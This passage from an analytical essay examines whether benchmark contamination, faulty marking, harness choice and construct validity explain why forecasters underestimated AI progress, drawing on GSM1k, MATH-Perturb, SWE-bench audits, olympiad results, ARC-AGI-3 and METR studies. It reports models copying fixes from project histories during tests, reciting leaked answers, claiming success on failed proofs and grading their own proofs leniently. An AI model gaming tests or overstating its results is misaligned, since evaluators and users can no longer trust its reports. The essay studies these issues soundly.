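The most careful matched test concerns GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without using language models. They then checked that the new problems were no harder. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of sets of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in fifteen minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two early models that could not have trained on GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets.

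The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's exact text tended to lose more (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably caused some of the drop, but not all of it. Even the models that had plainly benefited from leaks could do some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

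Zhang and colleagues considered two possible reasons why the leading models lost so little. The models' developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of a leak, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, leaked questions raise scores most for models that could not otherwise have solved them.

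Annual contests allow a similar comparison without anyone having to write new questions. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that most leading models had trained on the 2024 questions of the AIME, a qualifying contest for the US national olympiad. They therefore test models on each year's contests as soon as the problems appear, and their leaderboard flags models released later. GPT-5 averaged 91% across four contests from the first half of 2025, but OpenAI released it that August, when the problems had been public for months, so it may have trained on them.

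### Altered versions of MATH

The closest evidence about MATH itself comes from altered questions. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had doctoral students rewrite 279 problems from the benchmark's hardest level in two ways. The simple version has a different answer but can still be solved by the original method, while the hard version changes the wording slightly so that the method fails. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting together. The hard version chooses them in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12 instead of the correct answer of 1/36.

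| Model | Original problems | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple changes to MATH problems did not lower the score of OpenAI's o1-mini but lowered that of its GPT-4o by five points. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows roughly what heavy memorisation looks like. MATH has practice problems that developers may train on and separate test problems. After simple changes, MetaMath's score on the practice problems fell from 32% to 7%. On the test problems, where it had no memorised answers to rely on, its score rose from 5% to 8%.

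Seventeen of the 18 models scored 10 to 25 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. Some of that drop comes from harder mathematics, so the full drop overstates the effect of memorisation. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems that it had solved in an easier form, and attributed about 40% of them to the model misapplying memorised techniques.

### When the marking is wrong

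Marking errors often lower an AI's score by counting correct answers as wrong, although faulty marking is often mentioned together with leakage as though both made AI look better than it is.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults in public software projects. A system gets a description of the fault and the surrounding code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, a correct fix could fail because the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, a correct fix could fail because the tests checked for features that the description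 didn't ask for.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a strong model found difficult. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The 2025 survey's median forecast of 88% proved too high, but fair tests would probably have raised the best score, so part of the apparent overestimate may have been due to faulty tests.

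The audit also found leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes the name of a setting that the hidden tests required. If all 31 solutions depended on such knowledge, they would account for about six points of its score. To look for other leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns per task. All three reproduced some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

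OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it. The audit makes this plausible but does not measure how much exposure raised scores, because a model that can recite a fix has seen it but might have solved the problem anyway.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers counted 249. This time, a sizeable minority of the faults raised scores. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks were faulty mainly because their tests could pass an incomplete fix, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. If broken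 tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so the leading systems must have passed some broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or access to the published fix.

Some systems could look up solutions while taking the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives figures from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

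These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a count of leaked answers can overstate how much the leak raised a score. Fixes the model had looked up accounted for about 55 points of its original score, yet blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have found a fix by itself on roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had copied one.

### Could leakage account for 38 points on MATH?

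To rescue the median forecast of 2021, leakage would have to account for 37.6 of Minerva's 50.3 points.

| Comparison | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GSM8k, newly written problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 to about 8 |
| MATH, simple changes, GPT-4o (Huang and colleagues) | 5.0 |
| MATH, hard changes instead of simple ones (Huang and colleagues) | 10 to 25 for 17 of 18 models |
| SWE-bench Pro, published fixes out of reach (Hyrax) | 14.1 |
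| Needed to bring Minerva down to the forecast | 37.6 |

Every drop in the table is much smaller than the 38 points needed to vindicate the forecasters, including the drop on hard changes, which partly reflects harder problems. But the comparison is loose, because the figures come from later models, mostly on other tests, and a model that starts at 20% cannot lose 38 points however much it has memorised. The GSM1k result for leading models is also hard to apply to Minerva. If those models avoided a drop because they had mastered school arithmetic, the same reason would not apply to Minerva on MATH, where it still failed half the problems.

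One published result is large enough to account for the gap between Minerva's score and the forecast. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned MATH problems into templates whose numbers could be changed, and Huang and colleagues report that the models in that study lost between 58% and 80% of their original scores. A loss of that size would cut Minerva's 50.3% to between 10% and 21%, a range that includes the forecast. Huang and colleagues found smaller gaps in the newer models they tested and took this as a sign of progress. Models from before 2024, including Minerva, could have relied much more on memory than newer ones do.

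The best evidence on this comes from tests of Minerva itself. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) looked for memorisation in a smaller version of the model, with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They took the 100 correct answers in which the model was most confident and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for passages similar to the problems. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the problems. Next they reworded 20 problems that the model had solved, or changed the numbers, and found that it did not do clearly better on the originals. Finally, they discarded every solution worded too much like the official one, and the model's score held up even when they allowed fairly little resemblance.

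Google was checking its own model, and each check has gaps. The search covered the mathematical web pages but not the scientific papers that made up a similar share of the extra training text. Comparing wording will not catch a paraphrase. Twenty problems are too few to detect a small leak, but enough to make a very large one unlikely. If three in four of Minerva's correct answers came from memory, changing the numbers in those problems should have made most of its correct answers wrong.

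The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 43.4%, already 30.7 points above the forecast. The untested large version scored only 6.9 points higher, which also limits how much any extra memorisation by that version could have contributed.

Google built Minerva by training an existing model, PaLM, further on mathematical text. The largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH before this training and 33.6% after it, with one attempt per problem. A leak in PaLM's original training data would probably have raised PaLM's score too, so a leak large enough to explain the gain would more likely be in the added text. The web pages that Google searched made up nearly half of that text and were more likely than scientific papers to contain contest problems.

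The rest of the 50.3% came from repeated attempts. Minerva produced 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, which raised its score by 16.7 points. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct ones agree. Voting accounts for 44% of the gap between forecast and result. Even if a fair comparison allows only one attempt, leakage would have to explain about 62% of the correct answers to bring the score down to the forecast. An OpenAI model that Google tested for comparison also beat the forecast, scoring 19.1% with one attempt per problem.

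Marking on MATH did inflate the score slightly, because it is based only on the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the smaller model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. If the same 8% rate held for the 50.3% score, removing those answers would lower it by about four points.

Minerva also took Poland's national mathematics exam, apparently the May 2022 paper, which was probably too recent to be in its training data. The large version scored 65%, and the smaller one scored 57%, which matched the previous year's Polish average. The exam is easier than MATH, and the results are weak evidence of how well Minerva solves contest problems, but a model that had only memorised old solutions would have done poorly on it.

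Even if leaked questions produced most of Minerva's 2022 score, the 2021 forecasters' error might only have appeared later, because their median forecast of 52% for 2025 was still too low. In early 2025, o1-mini solved 95% of the hardest MATH problems after simple changes and 78.5% after hard ones, and memorised answers would have been wrong in both cases.

If MMLU scores fell by as much as the worst drop on GSM1k, most of the 10.4-point miss on MMLU would disappear, but the leading models lost far less on GSM1k. MMLU also tests a lot of factual knowledge, and seeing a question beforehand may help more with recalling a fact than with doing a calculation. Leakage could plausibly explain part of the MMLU miss, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

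### Problems that nobody has seen

A new olympiad problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, and problem setters try to make it unlike earlier ones. A model can still learn techniques from past contests, but human contestants do the same.

Olympiad results briefly supported the sceptics. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of their release. The USAMO requires full proofs, and two experienced olympiad contestants marked each solution. Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%, and the best reached 30%. Only one of the 168 solutions from the lower-scoring models earned full marks. Some of these models had matched top human contestants in contests that require only a numerical answer.

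Leakage cannot fully explain the collapse, because the format changed along with the problems. A model can find a number by spotting a pattern in small cases, but that earns little credit as a proof. Training that rewarded correct final answers had apparently taught the models to rely on such patterns, and some gave a final number when the problem didn't ask for one. The models almost always claimed to have succeeded.

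In the study, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9. An olympiad score from an unchecked AI marker would therefore be very weak evidence of ability.

Four months later, two companies reported gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Superforecasters in the XPT had given this outcome a 2.3% chance. Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, but the evidence for their scores differed. The contest's own coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as students' (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Dawn, citing Google, reported that the IMO president had confirmed the score. OpenAI had not entered the contest and ran the problems itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the model worked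 under the contestants' rules and that three former medallists independently marked each proof (quoted in the Himalaya Times, 2025).

Google's conditions had also become stricter since 2024, when its systems won silver with 28 points. The blogger Simon Willison noted that those systems took up to three days on some problems, and that people first translated the problems by hand. In 2025, a single model read the problems directly and finished within the time allowed to students.

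Neither leaked answers nor lenient marking can plausibly explain Google's result. OpenAI's result requires more trust, because the company supervised its own test and chose the markers. Even without it, Google's score is enough to show that the forecasters who gave gold a very low probability had underestimated real AI capability.

Publicly available models did not yet match this result. Balunovic and colleagues tested them on the same six problems, and the best scored slightly under 40%. The problems were equally new to all the systems, so the gap reflects differences between the systems or in how they were run. The experimental systems also had limits. In the published results, no model had solved the sixth problem, which Epoch AI rates in the top class of difficulty.

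Public models soon improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, reports an experiment with the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates. The official jury agreed to mark solutions that it knew came from AI. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running in a harness (surrounding software) designed for proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. This was a very clean test on new problems, because the team used systems that were available at the time of the contest.

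At the 2026 USAMO in March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. A panel of AI models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution but hardly changed the scores. GPT-5.5 later scored 98.2%, though OpenAI released it in April, after the problems were public. A year earlier, the best model released before the contest had scored just below 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. Petrov and colleagues' paper gives a better starting point of about 25%, because it counts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as released before the 2025 problems, but the rise is steep from either figure.

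In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at that year's IMO in Shanghai. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved perfect scores. Xiaohongshu's statement, which NDTV also quotes, implies that its marks came from the IMO's official judging process. The companies' own announcements are still the only public evidence for either score, whereas the IMO's president confirmed Google's score in 2025.

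## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

A model can legitimately get a high score on a test and still lack the ability the test is named after. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly, so their tests have to measure something observable instead. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what its makers intended. A written exam on the rules of the road has high construct validity as a test of whether people know the rules, but much less as a test of whether they can drive. Validity therefore depends on both the test and what someone concludes from the score.

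This objection predates the results it is now used to explain, so it was not invented to excuse the forecasts. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), published the year before Minerva, argued that AI researchers were treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general systems, and that such tests could not serve as general measures of progress.

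### Short tasks with one right answer

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had made up for the purpose. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures cover what the papers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. The review also left out tests that companies had released without a conference paper.

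The way benchmarks are scored helps to explain which tasks they include. In 81.3% of them, at least part of the score came from exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. This method is easy to run and consistent, but it works only for questions with one short correct answer. Planning a project or advising a client has many acceptable outcomes, so such work rarely becomes a test question.

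Borrowing questions from human exams can narrow a test further. The AIME, the American qualifying contest, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. They judge GSM8k, the school arithmetic test, to be generally valid for school mathematics, though they think leaked questions have probably helped to raise its scores. They also criticise its makers for not analysing the models' errors, and ask for more clarity when people use results on school problems to make claims about logical reasoning. By the same reasoning, Minerva's score on MATH was good evidence about contest problems with short answers and weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole.

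### Shortcuts and free guesses

A model can sometimes get the right answer in a way that has little to do with the ability the benchmark is named after. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will average 50% without knowing any of the answers.

A test can also measure the wrong thing altogether. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other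 bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a new model.

Most benchmarks also don't penalize wrong answers. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. The score does not show which answers were guesses, though anyone relying on the model's work would want to know. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, only one of which penalized made-up answers.

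Correct guesses do not excuse the low forecasts for MMLU, because the forecasters could allow for guessing. A standard correction rescales the scores so that pure guessing earns 0% and a perfect score remains 100%. With this correction, the forecast falls from 57.1% to 42.8% and the actual result falls from 67.5% to 56.7%, so the forecast error grows from 10.4 to 13.9 percentage points.

### Training towards the test

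Developers know which scores the public will see. Years of effort to raise one score will favour techniques that suit that test, even if no test questions leak, and Bean and colleagues regard this as a form of contamination. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that AI companies adjust their models to known benchmarks and researchers then design new benchmarks around what the models can do, a cycle with no equivalent in psychological testing. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune for benchmarks more aggressively than their rivals do.

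How much this training inflates a score depends on how well it carries over to other tasks. Minerva, which had extra mathematical training, did reasonably well on both MATH and Poland's school exam. But practice with one test's answer format might not help on any other task.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

A published score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts and sets how many attempts it gets. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The paper also cites differences between harnesses of up to nearly 48 points for a single model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that on some benchmarks, changing the harness alone can change which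 models look best.

The most striking case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The same model played the same games with two different memory setups. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter compacts it by replacing the older material with a summary.

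| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best scores in the two setups differ by 37.2 points, almost exactly the size of the forecasters' error on MATH. A forecaster who had judged Astra's ability perfectly could have been wrong by that much because they expected the other harness to be used.

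OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

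The plainer harness seems to have hidden some of the model's ability, since neither setting gave the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its products. Critics usually bring up harnesses to argue the opposite, that scores overstate ability. A harness that supplied part of the solution would be a different case. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own programs, and treats those results as the joint work of the model and its tools.

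A forecasting question that opened before September and named no harness should resolve on 62.7%, because the earlier scores from which people would have extrapolated came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like comparison between companies. Before Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did so. For a question about what the best available system can do under the settings its maker recommends, 99.9% is the right figure, but the question has to specify this beforehand.

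The choice of harness makes little difference to whether progress was fast. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had therefore underestimated AI's ability, though in a narrow setting. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

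### Why scores on different tests rise together

The same models do well on most benchmarks, which is hard to explain by flaws peculiar to one test. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models that took both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median stayed between 0.68 and 0.79 whether or not the two tests covered the same kind of subject. A model that is good at mathematics tests is usually good at programming tests too, which suggests that the tests draw on some shared ability.

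The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into a score between 0% and 100%. When a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, it scores 50%. A model one unit above that scores 73% on a test with a slope of 1 and 88% on a test with a slope of 2, so scores on a steeper test approach 100% with a smaller gain in ability.

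The fitting starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores, which come from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the results on one scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, so newer models tested only on the second can be compared with older models tested only on the first. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0. Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has a score of 150.

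The fit uses no dates, so the method doesn't force ability to rise over time, yet it rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 2.65 for GPT-5 in 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This doubling is less certain than the rise itself, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They also extended the trend in a straight line from September 2024, a date they chose as the worst case. The line was slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who trusted the trend would therefore have slightly underestimated ability, which is the usual direction of error.

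Several analyses have measured how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. They look for the weighted combination of test scores, or the underlying factor, that accounts for the most variation. These analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and one by Zhu and Krakauer.

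| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for batteries of human intelligence tests at 40–60%. The figures in the table are rough, because the highest comes from the smallest sample and the lowest from data in which Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. Still, all four analyses found one dimension far larger than any other.

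### Does the shared factor extend beyond the tests?

Release dates explain part of the agreement between tests. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years will show high correlations for that reason alone. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so most of it remained. The part Zhu removed still matters for judging forecasts, because it includes the real progress of newer models, which forecasters were asked to predict.

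Benchmarks may also agree because they share a format. In one analysis, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same marking format gave similar rankings more reliably than benchmarks meant to test the same thing. But most of this effect came from tests in which another language model marks the answers. Multiple-choice tests and tests with short written answers, the formats of MMLU and MATH, did not form clearly separate groups. Format therefore explains less of the agreement between ordinary capability tests than the overall result suggests.

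The same study gives more reason to doubt the benchmarks' names than their usefulness. Tests of "knowledge" and "reasoning" ranked models so similarly that one underlying ability predicted the answers about as well as two did. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore evidence that a model is good at tests of this general kind, but not that it has a separate reasoning ability.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may be training each tested ability separately. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which the scores would look much alike. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Models improve at everything people measure in both worlds, so correlations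 between popular tests cannot distinguish them. Tasks that nobody had trained for would reveal the difference, because models would improve much on them only in the deep world.

Besides general capability, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker dimension in benchmark scores, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general level predicted at tasks that involve using software over many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the gains apparently did not spread fully to mathematics. This hints that abilities partly have to be trained separately, but the dimension was only on the edge of statistical significance. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also hints at this, though they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

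Tests that imitate paid work offer a partial check. Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study were of this kind, and their scores correlated with those on the academic tests rather than forming a separate group. This is evidence for a broad ability, at least across the tests that developers report. But a model's scores on eleven of the benchmarks predicted its score on the twelfth slightly better when Zhu summarised them with three numbers instead of one. This was true for both academic and work-like tests, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. One number therefore summarises a model's scores well but probably leaves out some information.

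A better check would be an unusual test that no developer had prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, because its scored games are not public and differ from ordinary exam questions. But 25 demonstration games are public, and outsiders cannot tell how much a model has practiced on similar games. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore describes the ECI as a measure of the tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same.

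### One miss or many

The shared factor affects how much evidence several misses provide together. As an invented example, suppose scores on four benchmarks all beat their forecasts, and each result had a 30% chance of being an artefact, such as a lenient marking rule or a lucky choice of harness. If the artefacts were independent, the chance that they explained all four results would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If a single cause could inflate every score, and there was a 30% chance that it was present, the chance would still be 30%. A run of misses is therefore strong evidence against separate faults in individual tests, but almost no evidence against a habit of training models for every popular test.

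Forecasts for language models were too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench and the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. It would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated flaws in the five benchmarks explained these errors. The 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but all the large errors were underestimates.

Of the explanations in this section, only training for every test could account for all the early benchmark wins, but it defends the forecasters less than it seems to. In the contingent world, developers really did teach their models mathematics, reading and programming, and forecasters underestimated how many skills developers could improve at once. The forecasters might still have been right about performance on tasks outside that effort. The slower-than-forecast progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 would fit this explanation,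 although one small miss on an image test is weak evidence.

Forecasting questions could reduce the problem of artefacts by asking about an index of many tests instead of a single test. They would have to specify the version of the index as well as the date. Epoch AI, for example, refits the ECI as new results arrive, so a model's ECI value can change even when its own test scores haven't.

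## How well do high-scoring systems do real work?

AI systems usually do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but this supports a forecast of slow progress only if their work also improves more slowly than their scores. Critics often take the lower performance as proof that the forecasters were right, and tend not to separate it from slower improvement. Suppose a system's score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, while the share of its work that an employer would accept rises from 30% to 50%. The work is worse than the score throughout, but both have improved by 20 points, so a forecaster who expected slow progress was wrong about both. If the accepted share had risen only to 35%, that forecaster would have had a good case. Lower performance at work can still support a forecast of how useful AI would be on a particular date.

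The evidence is strong that high-scoring systems do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Evidence on how quickly they are improving at it is more limited, because few studies have measured the same kind of work more than once, but most of it suggests fast improvement.

### Programmers who expected AI to help

The best-known experiment is METR's, which ran from February to June 2025 and is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most of them used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took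 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the result only just excludes the possibility of no effect. The setting was also hard for AI, because these programmers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards.

The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. But the trial measured how much AI helped experts, not what the models could do alone. A model that can do half of a programmer's tasks may still slow the programmer down if they also use it for the other half, or if correcting its code takes longer than writing their own.

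The programmers had used the tools for months and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so later evidence based on workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves is weak.

### Code that passes the tests

METR then looked for an explanation by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial (*Research Update*, 2025). It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One did not implement the main function correctly, which the programmers' tests had missed.

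METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the four submissions that passed. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers took for the average task, so starting from the model's code seems to save time, whereas the trial had found a loss of time. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they do not seem to include the time a programmer spends instructing the model, waiting for it and reading what it wrote.

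Four submissions are too few to support a strong conclusion. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a much larger test. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, judged 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

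The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that the maintainers' inconsistency would not count against the models. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Poor style was a common reason, but some patches did not fix the fault or broke other parts of the program.

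The true gap may be a little smaller, because METR assumed that every patch that failed the automatic tests was bad. It checked 27 problems and found only one where a good patch had failed, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that faulty tests are more common than that.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer objects. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current systems.

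### Freelance projects and office tasks

Most work isn't programming, and results for other jobs vary widely. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief and files, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

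An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself, gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if a majority think that the agent's version meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. About 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. In one kind of failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered one that lasted eight seconds.

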